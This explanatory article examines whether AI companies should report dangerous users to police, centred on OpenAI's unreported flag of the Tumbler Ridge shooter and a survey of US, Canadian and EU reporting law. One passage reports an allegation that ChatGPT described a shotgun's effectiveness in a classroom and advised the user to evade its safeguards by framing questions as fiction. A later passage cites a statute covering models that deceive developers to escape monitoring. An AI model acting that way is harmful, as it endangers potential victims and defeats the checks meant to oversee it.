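# Whether AI developers should report misuse incidents to authorities when the law does not require it

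## The question, and the Tumbler Ridge case that raised it

Companies that run AI chatbots scan conversations for signs of dangerous use. Occasionally a scan finds someone who seems to be planning an attack, breaking into computers or trying to make a weapon. The company can close that person's account. It can also tell the police, though in most such cases no law requires it to. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses the term "referral" for a report it chooses to send to the police or another authority because of something a user has written.

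Online platforms have argued for years about when to report a user, as The Wall Street Journal noted in *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). AI companies faced the same question in February 2026, after a mass shooting in western Canada. OpenAI had found the killer's account eight months earlier and closed it, but had not told the authorities.

### From the flag to the apology

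In June 2025, one of OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old living in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether the company should refer her to the police. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages might signal real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

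A banned user can open another account. Van Rootselaar used a second one, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users missed. The company discovered it only after her name became public.

On 10 February 2026 she shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she had once been a student, and killed five children aged 12 and 13 and an education assistant before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP, 2026) counted eight victims killed in a statement issued eight months later.

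OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, an RCMP spokesman confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had considered alerting Canadian authorities about the shooter's account in 2025 but had found that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral. A company spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the threshold was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

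The threshold requires a danger to be both credible and imminent. A person who writes about shootings for days without naming a place or a date may seriously worry a reader and still not meet the requirement of imminence. OpenAI said it was cautious because it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit causes a person and their family.

Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. Two days later Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, describing the June decision and making a set of commitments. She wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see at the time. She added that the company had since brought in experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, and had made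 its criteria more flexible. The risk of violence must still be imminent, but the new criteria allow for a user who may pose that risk without ever mentioning the target, means or timing of an attack in a conversation with ChatGPT.

O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, so that referrals would reach the right officers quickly. She also promised better detection of returning banned users, periodic checks on the thresholds that trigger automated flags, and ChatGPT responses that direct people in distress to local help. She said that under the newer protocol, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

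It is easy to read too much into that statement, which was made with hindsight. Criteria loose enough to catch Van Rootselaar will also catch some users who would never hurt anyone, and O'Leary gave no estimate of how many. The statement does show that the outcome in June 2025 depended on where OpenAI had chosen to set its threshold, since the same messages would now lead the company to contact the authorities.

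The timing matters too. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", in a letter written sixteen days after the attack. OpenAI had therefore begun to revise its criteria before anyone died. She did not say whether the company had gone back over accounts it had closed under the older criteria, and a looser threshold that applies only to new flags does nothing about a user whom reviewers cleared the previous summer. Solomon took this up with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in early March. Among the assurances he obtained was that the company would look again at past cases in the light of its new protocols, as the law professor Robert Diab recounts in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*

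In April Altman apologised in a letter to the town. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", he wrote (quoted in Turki (2026), *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Eby had already said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. A company spokesperson declined to comment beyond Altman's letter when Fortune (2026) asked.

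### Confirmed facts, press reports and allegations

People who retell this story often mix claims that have very different levels of support. OpenAI itself has confirmed the automated flag, the human review, the decision not to refer, the ban and the second account. It has also said that it considered calling the police. By 21 February it had told Bloomberg, in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), that the systems behind the flag scan for several kinds of misuse, including the possible furthering of violent activities.

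Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal that a dozen employees disagreed and that some of them pressed their leaders to act. The description of the messages also comes from the Journal's unnamed sources. OpenAI has said nothing that contradicts either account, and if it "considered" a referral, presumably somebody there favoured one. But O'Leary's letter reproduces none of the June 2025 conversations, so readers cannot judge from it whether the reviewers misread an obvious threat or made a reasonable call on an ambiguous one, and much of the blame depends on which they did.

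A later, less well-supported report appeared in the magazine *Mother Jones* in September 2026. It described exchanges in which ChatGPT allegedly explained how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and allegedly advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The article does not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). If the exchanges are authentic, they bear on both how ChatGPT behaved and what its maker should have reported, which are separate failings.

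The strongest claims come from lawsuits. Victims' families have sued OpenAI, and so has the province of British Columbia. The province alleges that OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police, that leaders including Altman overruled the team, and that Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT to plan the attack. No court has tested these allegations yet.

### What others knew before the attack

OpenAI had a warning that the police did not receive, but several facts make it uncertain whether reporting it would have prevented the eight deaths.

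The police knew Van Rootselaar long before OpenAI did. In the days after the shooting, the RCMP said officers had visited her several times over her mental health and had at times taken her into custody for assessment (Global News, *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history*, 2026). Diab adds that hospitals held her involuntarily more than once. Police last visited her in the spring of 2025, shortly before OpenAI's system flagged her account.

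Two days after the attack, Bronskill (2026) reported that Dwayne McDonald, the RCMP's deputy commissioner in British Columbia, said police had also seized firearms from the house under Canada's Criminal Code and later returned them. The lawful owner, who was not Van Rootselaar, had petitioned to have them back.

Whether she used any of those guns is in dispute. McDonald said in February that the RCMP had never seized the main weapon from the school or the shotgun from the home. But an FBI complaint includes a suspect's statement that Van Rootselaar stole guns and ammunition from the family's safe and hid them in her room, and it links her to an SKS rifle that the RCMP had once confiscated, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026). Another court document that appeared in November contains the same allegation,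 according to Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

At least one person allegedly knew far more than either the police or OpenAI. In October 2026 US authorities arrested James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Washington state, and charged Bryant with conspiracy to commit murder in a foreign country. Prosecutors say Bryant and Van Rootselaar were in contact for at least six months before the shooting. Bryant allegedly gave tactical advice over the messaging service Discord, sent money for a lighter to set off an explosive device, and agreed to run a livestream of the attack. The authorities also say Bryant tried at various points to talk Van Rootselaar out of it but never called the police. The head of the FBI's Seattle office said nobody can know whether she would have gone ahead without the promise of a livestream, The Canadian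 Press reported in *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say* (2026).

The dates in the complaint are awkward for anyone who thinks the June 2025 conversations contained the plot. The messages in which the two discussed preparations run from November 2025 to the day of the attack, and it was in January 2026 that Van Rootselaar raised the idea of attacking her old school instead of a shopping mall. If the complaint is accurate, much of the planning that prosecutors describe took place after OpenAI had closed the first account. The reviewers in June may have been looking at a disturbed teenager who did not yet have a plan. (What she typed into the second account could change this, and O'Leary's letter gives neither its dates nor its contents.)

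None of this clears OpenAI. A referral in June would have gone to a police force that had recently visited the house and had at some point seized guns from it. Those officers could have seen more in a few days of messages about shootings than reviewers who had only the messages. A relative has said that the police returned the guns about a month before the attack. If so, the police still held them in June and would have had the referral on file when the owner asked for them back. The referral might have changed the decision to return them, or it might equally have led to one more mental-health visit to a home that had already had several.

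Diab uses the same facts to argue that an AI company is badly placed to judge danger, because it sees only fragments of language and does not know the person's medical history, criminal record or access to weapons. He is right about the missing context, but this is a stronger objection to asking a company to decide alone whether a threat is real than to asking it to pass on what it has to someone who has the rest of the information. How much stronger depends on how many harmless conversations would also be passed on.

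One small piece of evidence suggests that platforms hold information the police can use. The RCMP says it contacted the US Department of Homeland Security within days of the shooting because an online platform Van Rootselaar used, which it did not name, had supplied information. The FBI opened its investigation soon afterwards. But the information arrived after the attack, when officers already knew whose name to look for, so it is weak evidence of how useful the same material would have been among many unsolicited tips.

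### What counts as a misuse incident

The Tumbler Ridge case involved violence, but AI developers face the same decision OpenAI did with other kinds of wrongdoing. A misuse incident is an event in which a person uses an AI system to prepare, attempt or carry out serious harm. Because preparation counts, an incident can occur before anyone is hurt, when a report would do the most good but the company has the least evidence.

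In cases of violence, the company has to predict whether a user will act. As Diab points out, people ask chatbots to help with crime novels, act out scenes from video games and vent about those who have made them angry. Their words can match those of someone with a real plan. It is uncertain whether Van Rootselaar's June 2025 conversations were a misuse incident by the definition above. They were if she was rehearsing an attack, but not if she was writing out fantasies she had no intention of acting on. A reviewer had to decide which she was doing before the question of a referral could arise.

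Hacking leaves clearer evidence, because someone who uses an AI system to write malicious software or break into a network may do much of the work inside the conversation, where the company can read the code and sometimes see the target's name. Any doubt is usually about whether the user had permission, since security professionals hired to test a client's defences make very similar requests.

Weapons-making covers explosives and firearms as well as chemical and biological agents. The harm can be far larger than in any shooting, yet a single question about a toxin may look like a student's. Reviewers have to look for a combination of signs that makes an innocent explanation hard to believe, such as detailed questions about production together with an interest in buying materials unnoticed.

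A user may commit fraud by producing fake investment pitches, cloned voices or thousands of messages to lonely people, and each message can look harmless on its own. A reporting threshold based on imminent physical harm, like OpenAI's, does not cover these cases because the harm is financial.

Child-abuse material is different from other misuse because the content is often itself the crime, so a reviewer who finds a sexual image of a child does not have to predict what the user will do next. Legislators have found it much easier to require companies to report material they can recognise on sight than a state of mind they have to infer.

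The definition leaves out harm that an AI system causes without anyone asking for it. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, might break into a government database during a routine job without being told to. A company that discloses such an event is reporting on its own product and has no customer's privacy to weigh, whereas a referral exposes a customer to the police.

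### Required, permitted and forbidden reports

When a company believes it has found a misuse incident, the law can treat reporting in one of three ways. The first is mandatory reporting, a legal duty with a penalty for failing to report. Diab gives three Canadian examples: doctors who suspect child abuse, banks that detect suspicious transactions, and internet providers that discover child pornography on their systems. A company under such a duty has little to decide except whether the facts fit the statute.

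The law may instead permit a report without requiring one. Such a report is a voluntary disclosure. The OpenAI leaders who decided against making one in June 2025 were applying the company's own rule. AI companies in Canada had no general duty to report threats of violence, so the debate after the shooting was about whether to create one.

Reporting a user can also be illegal, because privacy statutes, rules on the confidentiality of communications and contractual promises can prevent a company from disclosing what the user has written unless an exception applies. For violence, the obvious exceptions are those for emergencies, which tend to depend on how serious and imminent the danger is. So a company may be free to report a user who names a school and a date, but have a much weaker legal basis for reporting one who only sounds angry. A high threshold for reporting can therefore reflect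 legal caution as well as reluctance to get involved.

These categories apply to individual reports, not to companies or types of user. Which category applies can depend on the country, the content, who receives the information and how much of it the company sends. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the company was in California, the user was in British Columbia and the police force was Canadian. A single conversation may contain a passage that the company must report and others that it must keep confidential.

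Where the law permits a report but does not require one, the company has to decide which users to refer, on what evidence and to whom. Legislators have to decide whether to leave that decision to companies or impose a duty to report, with penalties. A person can consistently think that OpenAI should have called the RCMP in June 2025 and that a law forcing every AI company to make such calls would do more harm than good.

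Diab opposes a strict duty to report. He prefers voluntary standards that governments, police and health professionals develop with the companies, because a company that fears a penalty for not reporting will protect itself by sending police large numbers of ambiguous conversations. His opponents think a for-profit business should not make this decision alone. The Tumbler Ridge case gives their argument considerable support, because OpenAI set the threshold, applied it in private, and told police about the account only after the shooting.

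## Step one: finding out whether a law already requires a report

Before a company decides whether to report a user, its lawyers have to find out whether the law already requires it to. As of December 2026, that depends mainly on the suspected crime and where the user lives. An AI company that finds sexual images of a child on its service must report them in both the United States and Canada. If it finds a user in either country planning a shooting, it can generally stay silent without breaking any reporting law, but if the user is in the European Union, it may have to tell the police.

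The table covers the main duties already enacted, so it leaves out Canada's Bill C-34, which Parliament has not yet passed. The last column shows whether each law would require a company to report a single user who is planning a single crime.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Maximum penalty | One user planning one crime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 18 U.S.C. 2258A | Actual knowledge of an apparent child sexual exploitation offence | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | As soon as reasonably possible | US$850,000 for a first failure, US$1 million for later ones | No: reporting a planned offence is optional |
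| Canada: mandatory reporting Act of 2011 | Reasonable grounds to believe someone has used the service for a child-abuse-material offence | Police (a national tip line for public web addresses) | As soon as feasible | C$100,000 for a company's third or later offence | Only if what the user wrote is already illegal material |
| California: SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | US$1 million per violation | No |
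| New York: RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | US$1 million, then US$3 million | No |
| EU: AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No |
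| EU: AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | Set by each member state | No |
| EU: Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Police or judicial authorities | Promptly | 6% of worldwide turnover | Yes, if the chatbot is a "hosting service" |
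| Germany: criminal code, section 138 | Credible knowledge of a plan for a listed crime, such as murder | The authorities or the person under threat | In time to prevent it | Five years in prison | Yes, for the individual who learns of it |
| France: criminal code, article 434-1 | Knowledge of a serious crime whose effects someone could still prevent or limit | Judicial or administrative authorities | None stated | Three years in prison and €45,000 | Uncertain |
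| UK: Terrorism Act 2000, section 38B | Information that might help prevent terrorism or catch a terrorist | Police | As soon as reasonably practicable | Ten years in prison | Yes, but only for terrorism |
| California: SB 243 | Yearly count of referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 | State Office of Suicide Prevention | Annual | Users can sue for at least US$1,000 per violation | No |

### Child-abuse material

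AI companies' strongest reporting duty concerns the sexual exploitation of children. Section 2258A requires providers of online communication and storage services to report any apparent offence they learn of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. This non-profit clearinghouse sorts the reports and passes them to police. In 2024 Congress added child sex trafficking and the online enticement of minors to the list of offences. OpenAI and other AI developers file these reports.

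A company has to report only what it actually knows about, and the statute does not require it to search. If the facts suggest only that someone is planning to produce or share such images, section 2258A permits a report but does not require one. Congress therefore left companies to decide what to do about crimes that have not happened yet, even in the area where US law does most to compel reporting.

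Canada's law similarly requires a company to notify the police if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is using, or has used, its service for a child-abuse-material offence. The material that triggers most American reports is visual by definition, but the Canadian offence also covers some written material. A sexual story about a child, typed into or generated by a chatbot, could therefore trigger a report in Canada but not in the United States.

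### Laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to require developers of the most powerful models to report safety incidents. Its definitions almost entirely exclude a user who plots a massacre with a chatbot's help.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
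- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only a catastrophic risk has much to do with ordinary users, and its definition is narrow. The model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

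The Tumbler Ridge attack meets neither condition, because it killed and injured fewer people than the statute requires and a shooting by a human being is none of the three things the statute lists. A hacker who directs a model through each step of a break-in probably falls outside the law too, because the hacker is providing the human oversight. A developer doesn't have to report even someone who is halfway through making a pathogen, since the harm has to occur first. The closest SB 53 comes to requiring a call to the police is its 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, but that deadline applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident.

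New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to report about the same rare events as California's law, but will give them less time to do so. State legislators amended it in early 2026 to follow California's definitions closely.

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower bar for harm. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, grave disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of the rules that protect fundamental rights. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable models) to track and report such incidents.

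"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's code of practice for these developers sets deadlines for the first report. After learning of its model's involvement, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code is voluntary, but the duty in Article 55 binds developers whether or not they sign it.

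Suppose a user in Lyon killed someone after planning the attack with a chatbot. The developer might well have to report the death to the European AI Office within ten days. The report would help officials judge whether the model is dangerous and needs correcting, which is the purpose of the AI Act. But Article 55 doesn't require a report while the attack is still a plan, so the required report would come too late to protect the victim.

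Article 73 is even less relevant. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to score borrowers, and general-purpose chatbots are not usually classed as high-risk. EU legislators have also postponed the main high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Europe's duty to report threats to life

A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closest to the duty many people wanted after Tumbler Ridge. It regulates online intermediaries such as social networks and web hosts. Article 18 applies when a hosting provider becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The provider must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it cannot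 identify that state, it can go to the authorities where it is established or to Europol, the EU's police agency.

This is a lower threshold than the one OpenAI applied in June 2025, because suspicion is enough and the crime need only be likely, not imminent. A company that reported users in Europe only when the risk was credible and imminent could break the law there, even though the same policy would be legal in British Columbia.

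All of this depends on whether a chatbot is a hosting service. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user has provided, at the user's request. A developer can argue that a chatbot doesn't fit this definition because people come to it for answers, it keeps their messages only to produce those answers, and much of what it stores is text the model wrote.

The opposing argument, that Article 18 covers these products, seems stronger given how people now use them. Users upload files and return to saved conversations weeks later, so the company is storing material they provided, as they expect it to. The threat will also usually be in what the user typed, regardless of who wrote the rest of the conversation. The argument is weaker when a user chooses a temporary chat that the company soon deletes. The Court of Justice of the EU has not settled the question, and a cautious company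 would act as though Article 18 applied.

Article 18 requires a company to report what it learns, but not to search for crimes. The Act bars governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor users and, according to its preamble, gives companies no legal basis for profiling people to detect crimes. Most fraud falls outside the reporting duty because it threatens money, not safety. Most hacking does too, though an attack on a hospital's systems could easily qualify.

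### General duties to report a planned crime

Some countries have laws, written long before AI, that require anyone who learns of a serious planned crime to tell the authorities. Under Section 138 of Germany's criminal code, a person who credibly learns of a plan for certain grave crimes commits an offence by failing to report it while someone could still prevent the crime. Warning the intended victim also satisfies the duty. The crimes covered include murder, robbery and hostage-taking, but not fraud or ordinary hacking.

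The German duty falls on individuals, so a reviewer in a company's Munich office who read a believable plan for a school shooting and did nothing could be prosecuted, whatever the company's policy on referrals. The duty applies only if the reviewer learns of a real plan, so it would not cover one who reasonably took a user's messages for fantasy. OpenAI's employees disagreed in June 2025 over whether a user's messages were fantasy or a real plan. It is also doubtful whether German law applies to a reviewer in San Francisco.

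Article 434-1 of the French Penal Code punishes anyone who knows of a serious crime and fails to inform the authorities while its effects can still be prevented or limited. On a common reading, the duty applies only once the criminal has at least begun to carry out the crime. It would therefore not cover a murder plot that a user has only described in a chat, although the article's wording looks broad enough to include one.

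In Britain, section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000 clearly covers plans, but only plans for terrorism, which in British law must have a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. A person who has information that might be of material help in preventing an act of terrorism must disclose it unless they have a reasonable excuse. If a teenager described a plan to shoot classmates out of personal hatred, a reviewer would have no duty under section 38B, but might have one if the teenager also mentioned a racist manifesto.

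US law contains no comparable general duty. The nearest federal offence, misprision of felony, applies to a person who knows of a felony and conceals it. Courts require an active step to hide the crime, so silence alone is not enough, and the offence does not cover future felonies. A few states go further. Ohio, for instance, makes it an offence to knowingly fail to report a felony, but only if the felony has already happened or is under way. Canada's Criminal Code requires people to report planned treason but imposes no such general duty for murder.

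A victim's family can still sue a company for staying silent, but the suit would fall under tort law rather than reporting statutes.

### State laws on chatbots

Several US states have passed laws about what a chatbot must do when a user is in distress. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user. Operators must have a protocol for handling suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referring the user to a crisis service. Families can sue over violations, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University noted in a comparison of countries' online safety laws. New York's law on AI companions also requires crisis referrals.

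Neither law requires operators to call the police. Their crisis protocols direct help to users who may hurt themselves, so they may not cover a user who threatens somebody else. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but the figures go to the state's suicide prevention office and must not identify anyone. No known state chatbot law requires operators to report violent users to the police.

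### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026 in response to Tumbler Ridge. The bill regulates social media and chatbots and creates a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. British Columbia had asked for a requirement that AI companies report violent content to the police, but the bill does not include one. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained about the omission in The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

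Section 51 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure another person. The chatbot must then direct the user to a crisis service that is available at that moment and lets the user talk to a human being. This goes further than SB 243, because it covers people who threaten others. But the user decides whether to contact the service, so a person set on an attack can close the window and nobody outside the company will know.

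Under section 58, each operator must give the Commission a digital safety plan that describes the criteria and processes, "if any", it uses to decide whether to notify the RCMP or another police force about a user who may kill or seriously injure someone. If the operator has notified the police, the plan must also state how often it did so, which forces it notified and in what circumstances. Because of the words "if any", an operator with no criteria can comply by saying that it has none.

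The Commission will see these plans in full. Operators must publish them too, but the published version must leave out the circumstances of each notification and anything else about it that could prejudice an investigation. Operators may also withhold technical or commercial information that they consistently treat as confidential. A company might try to use that exception to withhold its detailed referral criteria, arguing that users who knew the criteria could evade them.

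Section 17 could matter more than section 58 in practice. It requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the RCMP, what information to send and how to send it. The guidelines must cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Section 17 does not require the risk to be imminent, although the Commission could add that condition in its guidelines.

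Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, predicted in remarks carried by the radio station 620 CKRM after the shooting that a legal baseline for reporting was probably "not going to differ very much" from the policy OpenAI said it already had. The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) also quotes her calling a duty to report every suspicion "just not workable". Guidelines without an imminence test would fall between these two standards. A company could ignore them without penalty, but it would have to explain its own criteria to the body that wrote the guidelines.

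The bill itself does not require operators to notify the police, but the Commission might create that duty by regulation. Section 52 requires operators to take any measures that regulations may prescribe for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. Read literally, those measures could include notifying the police. That would be an odd use of the power, because the bill also provides for a review after five years to consider, among other things, whether Parliament should impose such a duty. In *Everything All At Once*, the University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist (2026) describes the government's approach as transparency now, with a decision later on whether it is enough.

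In 2021 the federal government consulted on a plan that would have made platforms monitor content and report quickly to the police, and critics warned that companies would over-report lawful speech. The next version, Bill C-63, which lapsed in 2025, excluded private messages and imposed no general duty to search. In March 2026, Geist's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way* compared a conversation with a chatbot to a text message or a search query and called for companies to disclose their policies instead. Bill C-34 follows that advice on reporting but not on privacy, because its exclusion for private messaging covers social media and certain other online services but not chatbots.

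It is not yet clear which chatbots the bill covers. The definition depends on whether a system can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and Geist thinks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would all meet it. Regulations will set the minimum number of users and may exempt systems built solely for certain purposes. A specialised coding tool might not be covered, even though hackers would find it more useful than a companion app. The notification provisions would rarely apply to hacking or fraud anyway, because they concern only death and serious bodily harm.

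The bill is still some way from becoming law. The House of Commons debated it in October 2026 and sent it to the heritage committee, which began hearings in mid-November. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, a blog post by howardalaw (2026), reports that by 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to take up amendments in the new year. Marc Miller, the responsible minister, says he is open to changes, and the government has the majority to decide which ones pass. A ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech have drawn most of the attention.

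If Parliament passes the bill, the guidelines will take longer still. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that a Conservative MP told the House the government itself estimates the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating. That points to 2028 for the first guidance on police notification, and to the early 2030s for the review of whether to make it compulsory. Without waiting for the guidelines, British Columbia Attorney General Sharma asked the federal government in September to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

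### Will disclosure lead companies to over-report?

Some critics think Bill C-34 already goes too far. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, makes this case in an Epoch Times article on the bill's AI provisions. He argues that a company cannot interrupt every conversation in which a user expresses a violent intention without scrutinising a vast number of harmless ones. It must then explain to a powerful regulator how it decides which of the worrying conversations to pass on. Because the duties are unclear and the penalties heavy, he expects companies to protect themselves by giving the police reports about people who were never dangerous. The police would then receive private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain.

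The Commission could fine a company C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater, and a court could impose up to C$20 million or 5% for offences such as defying the Commission's orders, according to a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG. A company risks a penalty if it fails to interrupt a conversation or file a plan, but not if it declines to call the police, because the bill creates no duty to call them. It may have a defence if it took reasonable care. The Commission must consider privacy and freedom of expression when it writes the guidelines.

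Neilson's point about monitoring is stronger. The Government of Canada's summary, *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, states that services would not have to monitor proactively for all harmful content. Section 12 does rule out a duty to search for "harmful content", which the bill defines as seven categories of material. But a chatbot cannot respond to a stated intention to kill unless some system detects it. Section 51 would change little for OpenAI, which already scans conversations for signs of violence. A smaller company that scans nothing would have to start, and once it had seen a threat, it would have to decide for the first time whether to tell the police. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's constitutional implications, lists protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the rights that the bill may affect.

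Publicity, like fines, pushes companies to over-report. Suppose a company's plan shows three police notifications in a year, and then one of its users kills someone. Journalists will find that number within hours. If the plan instead shows three thousand notifications, nearly all of which sent police to the homes of harmless people, those people are unlikely to make the news.

Disclosure could correct this if it covered results as well as volume. Section 58 requires disclosure of the number of notifications, but not of how many the police found useful or how many concerned someone who posed no danger. Companies may not know these results, because the police do not always share them. But regulations can add to what the plans must contain, and including the number of wasted referrals would give companies a reason to make fewer of them. Without that number, the Commission could see that a company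 had doubled its referrals, but not whether anyone was safer.

A mandatory duty would strengthen the same incentive, because a developer that stayed silent would then face a fine as well as bad publicity. Neilson's argument is therefore a stronger objection to British Columbia's proposal than to the current bill.

### Voluntary promises

AI companies have also made promises to governments that courts cannot enforce. On 29 September 2026, developers and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These commitments concern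 how companies control their own systems. An auditor might well examine how a company handles dangerous users, but the announced terms include no promise to report those users to authorities.

The signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security promise to share alerts about serious incidents. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. Neither the United States nor Google signed. The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reported that it sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Sharing an alert about a new method of attack can help other developers block it, but it is different from giving the police a user's name.

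OpenAI's promises to Canada after the shooting are more specific than either agreement, since they include looser referral criteria and a direct contact for the police. The promises bind only OpenAI, which can change its criteria again.

If a user in Ohio or British Columbia tells a chatbot about a plan to shoot people at work, no reporting statute requires the company to tell anyone. If the user is in Munich, Article 18 may require the company to tell the police, and section 138 may require a reviewer in Germany who finds the plan credible to report it. In all of these places, the company would usually have no duty to report a fraud or an ordinary break-in.

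## Step two: finding out whether the law allows a report

A company with no duty to report a user may still break the law by reporting them. Suppose a student tells a chatbot over several evenings that he wants to hurt his classmates, but never gives a date. Before the company calls the police, its lawyers have to check whether a privacy law forbids the disclosure.

### The US ban on disclosure and its emergency exception

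In the United States, the main obstacle is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Unless an exception applies, Section 2702 forbids the providers it covers from disclosing the contents of a customer's communications to anyone, or giving the customer's records, such as a name or an IP address, to a government body.

Under the emergency exception, section 2702(b)(8), a provider may disclose contents to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the emergency "requires disclosure without delay". The provider never has to disclose them, as Van Dort (2026) notes in *Closing the Reporting Gap*.

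Congress originally set a stricter test. The 2001 version applied only if the provider "reasonably" believed in an "immediate danger", according to the amendment history that the US Government Publishing Office (GPO) prints with the section. Congress removed "reasonably" and "immediate" in 2002. Since then an honest belief has been enough, and the danger no longer has to be immediate as long as the disclosure is urgent. For example, a shooting that is a month away can justify a call tonight if the student is going to collect a rifle tomorrow.

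The timing still matters. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) still count imminence among the Act's conditions in some form, because the Act demands an emergency. The student's case therefore depends on what else he wrote. If he has described a gun he has access to, a reviewer can honestly believe that the police should hear about it now. If he has only raged about people who humiliated him, the company would be stretching the exception by reporting him.

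The decision is much easier when a threat names its target. In autumn 2026, deputies in Florida arrested a woman at home after Anthropic reported a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office (Constantin, 2026, *You are never truly anonymous*).

OpenAI's threshold in June 2025, a "credible and imminent" risk, was stricter than the Act's wording. OpenAI's policy on government data requests, which Van Dort quotes, uses the statutory language about emergencies and does not mention imminence. So the company had chosen to report less than US law allowed, at least about a user in the United States.

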